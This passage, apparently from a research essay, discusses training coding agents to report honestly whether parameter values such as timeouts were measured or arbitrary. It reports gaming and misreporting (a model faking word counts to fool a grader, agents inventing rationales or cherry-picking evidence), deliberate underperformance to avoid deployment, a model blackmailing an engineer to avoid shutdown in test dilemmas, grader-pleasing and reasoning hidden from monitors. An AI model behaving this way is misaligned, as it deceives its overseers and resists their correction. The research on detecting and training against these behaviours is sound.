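The design assumes that a model has some usable information about the causes of its choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. They made up 100 characters who each had to choose between things such as condos or refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as ceiling height, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They trained the models on 5,000 choices that followed these weights, without showing them the weights.

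The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices. Before the models learned the characters' choices, their answers were almost unrelated to those weights, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result.

Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The second result is relevant to parameter choices because nobody deliberately taught coding agents to favor 30 seconds either.

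A correlation of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the variation unexplained. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect to find their answers, and they tested only decisions that weigh several attributes. Choosing a timeout can be such a decision, with the p99 in the log, the timeouts elsewhere in the code and the team's guidelines as the attributes. The choice is arbitrary if none of these has much weight.

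Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used counterfactual tests to produce training examples. In one task, a model answered a question with a hint in the prompt, such as "Hint: B", and then again without it. The researchers trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. Similarly, one could ask a coding agent what timeout it would have set if the log had shown a p99 of 2 seconds, then check its reply by rerunning the task with the log edited to show that value.

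Li and colleagues found signs that models explain themselves better than other models can, both in this task and in two that involved internal activations. In one of the activation tasks, models described what kinds of text activated particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100, compared with 70 for a Qwen model of about the same size and 74 for a much larger Llama. Closely related models did as well as the copy. The advantage is small here, but it is a reason to have the agent's own model write the tags.

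### Separating the report from the work

Damani and colleagues combine the rewards for accuracy and calibration. Their model earns 1 point for a correct answer, minus a Brier penalty on its confidence whether or not the answer is right. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right and the model reports *q* as its confidence, the average reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*², so the answer most likely to be right earns the most on average. They warn that rewarding calibration alone can backfire, because a model can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

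This guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary choices. The average penalty for an honest report is *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.21 when 70% of the choices are arbitrary and zero when all or none are. If the penalty affected how the agent chose values, the agent could reduce it by making its choices more predictable. For example, it could ignore the log every time and report with certainty that the timeout was arbitrary.

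An agent could also vary its answers less to make them look reasoned. If it wrote 30 in every run, a label based on resampling alone would wrongly mark the choice as reasoned, but the agent would still fail the counterfactual test. An agent that learned to pass both tests by following the log would have improved.

A developer can reduce these incentives by rewarding a model's report on its work separately from the work itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one way to do this. After answering a user, a version of GPT-5 Thinking received a separate message requesting a "confession". The confession had to list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. Another model scored the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the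 answer.

In one exercise, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, apparently to fool a grader that counted badly. This is much like inventing a latency figure, since both attach a false measurement to the thing supposedly measured. The model admitted in its confession that it had missed the required counts. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the false counts in the letters, but the model confessed to nearly all of them, even though the same weak grader scored the confessions.

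Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. Based on OpenAI's definition, this appears to be a share of all cases, so if the model broke instructions in a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, not concealment, so the training may have made the reports more thorough rather than more honest.

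*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might confess even to a grader it can fool. If a lie succeeds half the time and an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, the model earns more reward by confessing. An agent that invented a p99 can easily convince the grader with a confession, because the transcript shows that it never opened a log. But if it read the log and then wrote 30 out of habit, the transcript contains little evidence to support the confession. The design therefore uses labels from repeated runs.

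Their results also suggest that models' confessions disclose what the model did more readily than why. In one test, the instructions implied that a score above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. The model's confessions often disclosed that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. In other tests, which measured the influence of a hint or a bias, a monitor that read the model's confession often did worse than one that read its chain of thought.

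Chains of thought may become less useful for this purpose. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If the written reasoning never mentions the timeout, a monitor can't use it to find out why the model chose that value.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the calibration reward by using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. An agent could likewise give one probability that the p99 is 10 seconds and another that this figure determined the timeout. A reviewer would then know whether to check the log or the formula.

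### Over-labeling and pleasing the grader

The easiest way for a model to fail is to call every choice arbitrary. If 70% of the training choices are arbitrary, a model that always gives a 0.7 probability of arbitrariness is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a reviewer judge any particular value. Its average Brier penalty is 0.21. If it can sort the choices into two equal groups, one 95% arbitrary and the other 45%, reporting those probabilities lowers the average penalty to about 0.15. The Brier score therefore rewards distinguishing between choices, but a model that can't do so scores best by always stating 0.7.

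Damani and colleagues' results show that a model's confidence can be well calibrated without being a good guide to which answers are right. On the questions with missing paragraphs, their model's confidence was within 3 percentage points of its accuracy on average, but it scored only 0.69 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A developer should therefore report both how often the model calls a reasoned choice arbitrary and how often it gives a reason for an arbitrary one. The test projects should also contain different proportions of arbitrary choices. In a project where only 20% of choices are arbitrary, a model that still gives each choice a 0.7 probability of being arbitrary receives an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.16 if it gave 0.2.

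A model may also learn to produce whatever its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Mythos 5 could likewise have learned to flag minor decisions as judgment calls because its grader rewarded it; the habit weakened when Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of a grader.

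A model is less able to score well through flattery when its labels come from experiments than when they come from a grader's opinion. But the model could still learn a shortcut, such as answering "arbitrary" whenever the task has no log file. Tasks in which agents read a log and then ignore it would expose that shortcut.

The ordinary code reward can also discourage honesty. If graders mark down code with comments such as "not measured", the agent may stop admitting guesses in its private reasoning too. According to the LessWrong roundup, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes this effect. In one experiment, models had to cheat to succeed at a task, and the researchers penalized any mention in the output of reading the code that checked their work. The share of cases in which a monitor could detect the cheating in the models' reasoning fell from about 80% to about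 10%, though the models still succeeded at the task more than 95% of the time.

Using two copies of the model would keep the reward for reporting from changing the agent's choices. Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained only the copy that explained it. A company could similarly leave its coding agent unchanged and train a copy to read the session and write the tags. It would have to train the copy on new labels whenever it updated the agent.

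### Does honesty training carry over?

A model trained on timeouts might still invent reasons for tolerances, pool sizes or a choice of database. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with bad behavior in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an AI resisted temptation in scenarios much like the test. The rate of bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's replies in the training conversations also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

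Even so, training on scenarios like the test didn't improve results on separate audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users faced the dilemmas and the AI advised them, reduced bad behavior on the test about as much and also led to better results on an audit. The equivalent for parameters might be conversations in which an engineer asks how to document a timeout that nobody has measured.

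Lindsey is less optimistic. Writing seven months later about Anthropic's models, he reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training examples worked only narrowly, and they had to try many datasets to find one that worked broadly. A first attempt at training models to label arbitrary choices would probably work only narrowly too.

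Before training on the advice conversations, they had Claude rewrite each reply to fit its guidelines better. Without this step, which was one of their most effective, the rate of bad behavior was 19%, about 19 times as high as with it. The same step would be risky for rationales. Although rewriting can improve ethical advice, it can make a reason for a timeout less faithful, and a model trained on polished reasons might learn to write more convincing fabrications. The examples should keep the reason that the counterfactual tests support, even if it is dull.

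Kutasov and colleagues also suspect that training a model to answer questions about facts it doesn't know can teach it to make up answers on that topic. Training a model on many confident explanations of the timeout values it chose could have the same effect if it has no access to what caused those choices. Including examples where the model correctly answers "I can't tell" would reduce this risk.

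Other studies disagree about how well honesty training carries over to other tasks. *Spilling the Beans*, another paper in the LessWrong roundup, describes a model trained on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The model then admitted to hidden objectives in different tasks, scoring 0.98 out of 1 for revealing whether it had one, compared with 0 for the untrained model. It still pursued the objectives, but labeling arbitrary choices only requires a change in what a model reports.

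Lie detection has transferred less well. Anthropic studied models trained to detect lies and found cases where they barely beat models that had only been prompted, and where larger prompted models often beat them. Anthropic also notes that a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. An agent does this when it leaves a number without a comment, so a test of honest labeling should also count missing labels.

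Dishonesty doesn't seem to spread easily either. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a LessWrong post, describes training mid-sized models on either true reasoning or their own plausible but false reasoning. The two kinds of training usually had nearly identical effects on later behavior. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew made it only slightly more dishonest on unrelated matters. If honesty isn't a single trait in these models, teaching a model to be honest about one kind of parameter may do little to make it honest about another.

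A developer could test whether this ability transfers to other kinds of parameters by leaving one kind out of training. If a model trained on timeouts, retries and pool sizes also labeled numerical tolerances correctly, that would be evidence of transfer. A better score on new timeouts would not be, because the model had already trained on that kind of parameter.

### Would users be better off?

Honestly labeling values as arbitrary could make users trust sound work less. Suppose one agent submits 20 values and labels 14 of them arbitrary, while another submits the same values with an invented reason for each. A reviewer may think the first agent careless and approve the second agent's code, even though the two programs behave identically. If developers then train models on users' ratings, they will reward inventing reasons.

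Better wording can partly remedy this. If someone ran the load test, "Any value from 20 to 60 seconds passed the load test" is more informative than "arbitrary" and sounds more competent. Some loss of trust may still be appropriate, because a reviewer who relies on an invented latency figure is more confident than the evidence justifies.

Another objection is that users need a good reason for each value more than a faithful account of how the model chose it. If so, training could focus on finding evidence for the values, which is easier to check than such an account.

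But an agent that looks for evidence only after choosing a value may stop at the first evidence that fits. It could search five logs, find one quiet week that supports its choice of 30 seconds, and cite only that week. Every fact in its comment would be true. If a label showed that the agent chose the value first, the reviewer would know to ask what else it had found.

When a wrong value could take down the shop, measuring is clearly better than admitting that the value wasn't measured, so one could argue that training should teach agents to measure more instead. But before the shop opens, there may be no payment traffic to measure. An agent that sets the timeout at that stage can label it "not measured" and add a reminder to check the p99 after the first week of sales.
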